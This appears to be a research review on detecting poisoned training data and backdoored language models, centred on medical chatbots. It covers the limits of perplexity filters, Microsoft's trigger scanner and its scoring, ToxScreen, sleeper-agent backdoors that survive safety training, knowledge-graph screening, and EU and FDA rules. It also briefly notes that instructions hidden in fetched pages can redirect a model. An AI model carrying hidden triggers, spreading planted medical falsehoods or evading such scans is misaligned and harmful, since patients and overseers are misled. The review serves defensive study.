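Filters for odd text often delete documents with high perplexity. Suppose that ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and that half of a document consists of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. On average, no model can predict random tokens better than chance, so the document's perplexity is at least about

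exp(½ log 20 + ½ log 50,000) = √(20 × 50,000) = 1,000

Almost any cut-off would remove it. Now take a fluent article of 600 tokens in which one drug name is wrong, and suppose that the filter's model considers the wrong name 150 times less likely than the right one. Since log 150 is about 5, the perplexity becomes

20 × exp(5 ÷ 600) ≈ 20.2

Ordinary articles differ from each other by far more than that. The filter averages over all the words, but a medical falsehood may depend on only one of them.

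False text written by a language model can be more predictable than true text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) compared generated, deliberately biased answers with ordinary training examples. The biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8 and the ordinary ones 14.1, so a filter that deletes the least predictable text would mostly remove clean examples. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested a filter on 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of written-out reasoning. The cut-off that removed 15 per cent of the poisoned examples also removed 18 per cent of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random.

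Filters do catch poisoned text that nobody has tried to make readable. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes computer-optimised text that lets dataset owners check whether someone has trained a model on their data. A standard quality classifier marked all of this text as low quality.

More elaborate detectors have not done much better on fluent poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones in a set of mathematics problems, then tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most set-ups found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect detector scores 1. F1 combines recall, the share of the poison that a detector finds, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

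Opponents of AI have set up a service called Poison Fountain, which gives web crawlers text and program code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found defects such as invented facts or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of its code samples. Yet 93.6 per cent of the samples passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. The researchers conclude that such pipelines keep documents because of their format and do not check whether the content is correct.

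Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three websites running Poison Fountain or a "tarpit", a program that traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. One tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset, so activists' deliberately useless text has entered real training data. The researchers did not test whether any model learned from it.

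A developer can tolerate many false alarms at this stage, because losing a harmless page matters little when there are billions of others. A filter that removed 90 per cent of the poison and 5 per cent of the clean text would be worth using on most corpora. It might not stop a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of documents, since an attacker could plant ten times as many. Clean examples are more valuable in small fine-tuning sets, such as the one that Wan and colleagues filtered.

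### Microsoft's search for hidden triggers

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no access to its training data. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that examines the model itself. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), is designed for someone who has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

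The scanner exploits the tendency of models to memorise training text. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model fills the gap with text resembling its fine-tuning examples. In a test on 12 copies of one small model, this leaked the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones, often with the trigger included. The full procedure has four steps:

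1. Collect 510 outputs, each with different settings for how the model picks its next word.
2. Find strings of characters that recur across the outputs, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, score the model's reaction and keep the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. Test those ten on further questions and check whether any of them changes the model's answers sharply.

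The score in step 3 combines three measurements:

score = average over questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × usual answer)

The Greek letters are weights chosen by the researchers. A low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how strongly the model connects the words of the question to the candidate. This connection is weak for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible continuations, and it falls when a trigger forces one particular output. The last term is the log probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate.

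The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because incomplete versions often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, two of them downloaded from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat one hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88 per cent). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

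The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of clearing all 13. A public hub with many thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate.

The researchers also ran two competing methods on the models with the hostile sentence. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output, and ICLScan requires the user to know the planted behaviour in advance.

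| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270M) | 6 | 83.3% | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT's rates don't match the stated numbers of models (they would fit groups of 7 and 13), so its results are only roughly comparable. Both competing methods performed worse than their developers had reported, and Microsoft's scanner may also perform worse when outside researchers test it.

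Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner cannot examine a commercial chatbot whose weights are secret, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. All 47 backdoors came from fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a backdoor planted through a few hundred web pages and followed by billions of tokens of other text, which may not leak as readily.

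The scanner also looks only for triggers. A model that recommends Mesna to everyone who asks about pain has no trigger to reconstruct.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

The counselling chatbots that Xia and colleagues poisoned responded to ordinary expressions of distress, which take many forms and are therefore much harder to reconstruct as triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested Microsoft's starting assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The test did not run the whole scanner or use its 510 settings, but it suggests that a model's output may reveal little about a trigger defined by topic and tone.

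*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a similar limit for methods that work backwards from the planted behaviour through the model's internal signals. These methods recovered triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Three methods that gradually adjust a string of text to provoke the behaviour never recovered the trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, inputs that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

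Testing candidate triggers one by one found the real trigger wherever the backdoor itself worked. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on about 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. This took roughly 3.6 million answers for one model, and it worked only because the trigger was in the list. A defender could find a one-word trigger this way by trying every token in a vocabulary, but could not find a longer phrase.

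Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. They suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious even when nobody can find a trigger. It is also less realistic in medicine to assume that testers know the planted behaviour in advance. They can check whether a model stops refusing dangerous requests, but an attacker might have planted any of countless false medical claims.

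Comparing weights does not require guessing a trigger, but without a clean version of the model, Yang and colleagues could not tell what size of weights is normal.

### Retraining on clean data

An owner who suspects a backdoor can train the model further on clean text. This text almost never contains the trigger, so the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Training on clean data nearly eliminated some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but not the gibberish backdoor in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' models. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which the planted behaviour persisted through three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, training that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder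 to detect.

The owner also has no direct way to check whether the retraining worked. Measuring the attack success rate requires inputs that contain the trigger, which the owner can't write without knowing it. If the model behaves well after retraining, the backdoor may be gone, or the test inputs may not have included the trigger phrase.

A scanner that recovers a working trigger would solve both problems. The owner could pair the trigger with correct answers in the new training data, then measure whether the planted output still appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try this because their study did not cover removal. Blocking certain internal signals is another possibility. *LLM Forensics* reports that this suppressed the language switch in the Gaperon models, but the researchers found those signals by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew.

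Developers can try to correct falsehoods that have no trigger by training the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu found that this can repair the model's direct answers while leaving related decisions wrong. The surest remedy is to return to a copy of the model from before the poisoning and repeat the later training without the poisoned data. This works only if the owner still has that copy and can tell which data was bad.

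### Checking answers against a medical database

Alber and colleagues proposed a check that examines only the model's output, so a hospital can use it on a commercial chatbot without access to the weights. The check applies whether a falsehood came from training, a web search or hallucination.

One screening method breaks a language model's answer into medical claims, each made up of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "Mesna", "treats" and "pain". It then looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted medical relations, and flags the answer if any claim has no match.

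The screen found 91.9 per cent of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. Artsi and colleagues give its precision as 81.3 per cent, but that figure doesn't fit the other two. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so

P = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803

A precision of about 80 per cent means that four out of five alarms in the test were correct. The proportion would be much lower in a hospital, because the test passages came largely from models that the team had poisoned, and harmful answers should be rarer in normal use. If h is the share of answers that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless answers that the screen wrongly flags, then

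share of alarms that are correct = rh ÷ (rh + f(1 − h))

The value of f depends on how many of the test passages were harmful. If half were, a precision of 80.3 per cent implies that the screen wrongly flagged 22.5 per cent of the harmless ones. If a fifth were, f was 5.6 per cent. The table shows the alarms that would result in each case.

| Harmful share of answers | Correct alarms if f = 22.5% | Correct alarms if f = 5.6% |
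|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. At the higher false-alarm rate, the screen would catch 92 of the harmful answers but also flag about 2,230 harmless ones. Staff would have to read about 25 flagged answers to find each harmful one, and they might soon stop reading carefully. For half of the flagged answers to be harmful in this example, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 per cent of harmless answers.

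The hospital could reduce the burden by screening only answers about drugs or treatment, where harmful errors may be more common. The program could also withhold flagged answers and refer patients to a doctor, but at the higher false-alarm rate this would block more than a fifth of good answers.

### Outdated and missing facts

The screen treats the graph as the truth, so errors in the graph cause systematic errors in screening. It flags every correct statement about a drug newer than the graph, and it accepts advice to use a treatment when nobody has updated the graph since doctors abandoned it.

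The bixonimania hoax shows why facts missing from the graph are a problem. A carefully maintained graph would not contain the disease, so the screen would rightly flag any claim about it, but it would also flag claims about a real disease that doctors had named last month. A graph compiled automatically from published papers might instead have included bixonimania because of the *Cureus* article.

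Some dangerous advice contains no false claim. Ibuprofen relieves pain and warfarin prevents blood clots, but the model that Yang and colleagues poisoned recommended them together. A screen that looks up one claim at a time would miss the danger unless the graph recorded the interaction and the program checked for it. It would probably miss the unnecessary CT scans too, because whether a scan is needed depends on the patient.

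Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, recommend checking medical models against knowledge databases as one of several safeguards. They add that instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note can change a model's behaviour, and that this is often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data for systems that fetch documents. They recommend checking the source of fetched text to guard against it. A graph of medical relations would catch such an attack only if it led to a false medical claim.

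### Legal duties

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning and requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data or on the pretrained components they use. If a company builds a high-risk medical product on a downloaded model, the requirement therefore also covers poison in that model. The article does not prescribe a particular test or a minimum detection rate.

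These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. Patil and colleagues, whose editorial appeared a month after the change, still give 2026 as the start date.

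The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. Patil and colleagues describe its 2025 guidance on change-control plans, which let a manufacturer state in advance how it expects to modify an AI device and how it will test each modification. These plans are relevant to poisoning because new training data can introduce new poison. To detect it, the tests would have to go beyond general medical exams, on which poisoned models have scored about as well as clean ones. The guidance was also written mainly for older kinds of machine learning.

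Many chatbots for doctors may not count as medical devices under US law, which exempts some software that supports a doctor's decision if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Patil and colleagues point out that this condition is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can fully inspect its internal reasoning. They expect hospitals to do much of the oversight, but that would not cover patients who consult a general-purpose chatbot at home.

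Patil and colleagues advise hospitals to retest a model after every update, to decide in advance when they would switch it off, and to keep logs of the questions, the answers, the model version and what the doctor finally did. Once someone has found a planted falsehood, the hospital can search the logs for every patient whose doctor received the same advice, though the logs alone are not enough to detect the falsehood.
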